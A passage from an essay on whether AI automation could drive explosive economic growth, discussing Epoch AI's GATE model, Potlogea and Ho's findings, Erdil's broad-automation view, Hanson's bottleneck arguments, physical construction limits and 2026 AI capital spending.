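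But the economy approaches the singularity more slowly. In the example with α = 0.8 and φ = −2, the combined feedback strength x_K falls from 0.33 to 0.18 if χ = 2, and to 0.10 if all capital is as hard to expand as computers.

### What GATE predicts

GATE combines these costs with a model in which growing computing power lets AI take over more tasks. An imaginary planner decides each year how much the world consumes and how much it invests in computers, research and ordinary capital. As in Jones and Tonetti's model, the tasks are poor substitutes for one another.

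In announcing its paper *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI reported that growth in the model during automation was 2 to 20 times the recent average of about 3 percent a year. Investment in computing could exceed a tenth of world output, about 50 times its 2025 level. Most of this spending came before AI produced much of value, because the model's planner expected automation to pay for it later.

Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, found that growth could exceed 20 percent a year once AI could do about 30 percent of tasks. Growth above 30 percent usually required AI that could do 50 to 70 percent. They then added three obstacles: companies capture only part of the benefit of their research, investors don't know how far automation will go, and workers can't change jobs. With all three, growth was still 12 percent a year when 40 percent of tasks were automated, about as fast as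 East Asia grew at its peak.

In this model, therefore, adjustment costs don't keep growth near its historical rate. However, the model's short-term predictions have been poor. With the default settings, world output grows 23 percent in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho call extremely unlikely. The planner also invests about $25 trillion in AI in 2025, and adding uncertainty and uncaptured research benefits lowers that investment only from 24 to 15 percent of world output. Actual spending was a small fraction of either figure. Potlogea and Ho list possible reasons, including fear of regulation and the difficulty of automating physical work, but don't know which matters most.

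A gap this large might mean that investors are mistaken, as Potlogea and Ho partly believe. It could equally mean that the model makes it too easy to turn investment into useful AI workers. Epoch AI acknowledges that the model does this in one way, by letting software replace people at every task, when many tasks would also require building robots.

GATE provides little evidence about automated research in general, because it holds technology outside AI constant and caps the efficiency of chips and software. Growth accelerates in the model because people accumulate computers and other capital, so it is evidence about how fast accumulation could become, but not about whether x is positive.

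### Growth from broad automation

Some researchers expect this kind of growth. In Epoch AI's *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, Ege Erdil argues that the important feedback comes from automating work across the economy and reinvesting the output in capital, chip production and higher productivity. He gives less weight to AI systems that improve their own software.

One reason is that research is harder to automate than it looks. *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, by Erdil and Matthew Barnett, argues that most of a researcher's tasks depend on abilities such as acting independently and keeping track of a long project. An AI system with all these abilities could also do most other jobs, which would create much more value than research. This is a good argument about where most of AI's economic value will come from, but a weaker one about what happens first,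 since a laboratory could use its first capable systems for AI research while other industries were still deciding how to use them.

If Erdil is right that software can't explode by itself, construction time matters a great deal, and a fixed construction lag rules out a singularity. Growth could still be fast. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *AGI is still 30 years away*, Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu doubt there will be an intelligence explosion but expect explosive economic growth, and the episode's subtitle mentions the economy doubling every year.

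If output doubled every year and construction took two years, the output that paid for today's new capital would be only a quarter of today's output. At a saving rate of 25 percent and with 5 percent wear, each unit of capital would have to produce about 12 units of output a year, 36 times as much as in the invented economy. The requirement would fall to about 4 units with a six-month lag and about 3 with no lag. So annual doubling requires much faster construction, much more productive capital or a far higher saving rate.

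### Is there a speed limit on building?

*Does a need for broad automation really place a speed limit*, by an engineer who works on AI systems, questions whether physical capital has to grow slowly. South Korea's capital stock grew about 13.2 percent a year at its peak (Young's figure for the late 1970s is higher), and China's electricity production grew about 14.2 percent a year from 2004 to 2007. At those rates, capital and power supply double in a little over five years. But people did the work in those economies, so the engineer argues that these rates don't show how fast automated factories could expand.

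Much of the cost of complicated equipment is skilled labour. A hospital scanner can cost more than $1 million, largely because specialists make its parts in small numbers with equipment that other specialists designed. If AI could supply that skill almost for free, the same spending would buy far more scanners. The engineer also expects a richer society to prefer better medical equipment and computers to ten times as many houses, so growth might need less heavy construction than in the past.

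The post derives one physical limit on growth from the fact that a solar panel takes about a year to generate the energy used to make it. An economy that ran entirely on solar power and used as much electricity per unit of output as before therefore couldn't grow more than 100 percent a year. At 30 percent growth, making additional panels would take about 30 percent of all electricity. This limit is generous because it leaves out the time needed to build panel factories, connect the panels to the grid and get permits for both.

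One reply to the post points out that people may still want to decide what to build and to check the results. Google reported that AI generated 30 percent of its code, but its programming speed had risen by only 10 percent. Free skilled labour would not remove these delays unless people also handed over the decisions.

Hanson (1998), in *Is a singularity just around the corner?*, warns against assuming that the economy must speed up as much as its computers do, because other physical processes still take time. Land, energy, specialised workers and regulatory approval can also be bottlenecks. He notes that even free electricity would have had only a minor effect at first, since most of the price of electricity covered its delivery.

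Hanson also argues that a few spectacular investments aren't enough to make the whole economy grow very fast. Investors fund projects until the least attractive one earns only the market return. For very fast growth, even that project has to earn a very high return, so a new technology would have to improve almost every type of capital. Computers had not done this when he wrote. AI that could do any job might, but AI that improved only software would not.

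### Construction in 2026

Spending on AI is rising much faster than any country's capital stock ever has. *GATE* estimates that the major AI companies spent roughly $200 billion in 2024. Tom's Hardware (2026), in *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*, reported that the four companies had invested $410 billion in 2025 and planned to invest 77 percent more in 2026, though not all of this money is for AI.

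Computing power for AI has grown even faster. The GATE paper cites a trend in which the computing power used in the largest training runs grows about 100,000-fold every ten years, or 3.2-fold each year. Part of this growth comes from better chips and from companies devoting a larger share of their chips to a single model, so the number of chips has grown more slowly.

A small industry can grow this fast by drawing workers, materials and electricity away from the rest of the economy, but not for long. If the four companies' investment kept rising 77 percent a year, in about five years it would reach a tenth of today's world output, which is about $110 trillion a year. To continue at that pace, it would soon have to displace a large part of other spending, unless world output began to grow much faster.

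Spending more money also doesn't get additional chip plants built much sooner. If a company started building one in October 2026 and took as long as the plants in the study of construction times, production would begin between the middle and the end of 2028. Until then, extra spending can use spare capacity in existing plants and data centres, but once that runs out, it mainly raises prices. Michael Burry attributes the rising rents of some older AI chips to shortages of memory and power, which are what one would expect when demand grows faster than people can build.
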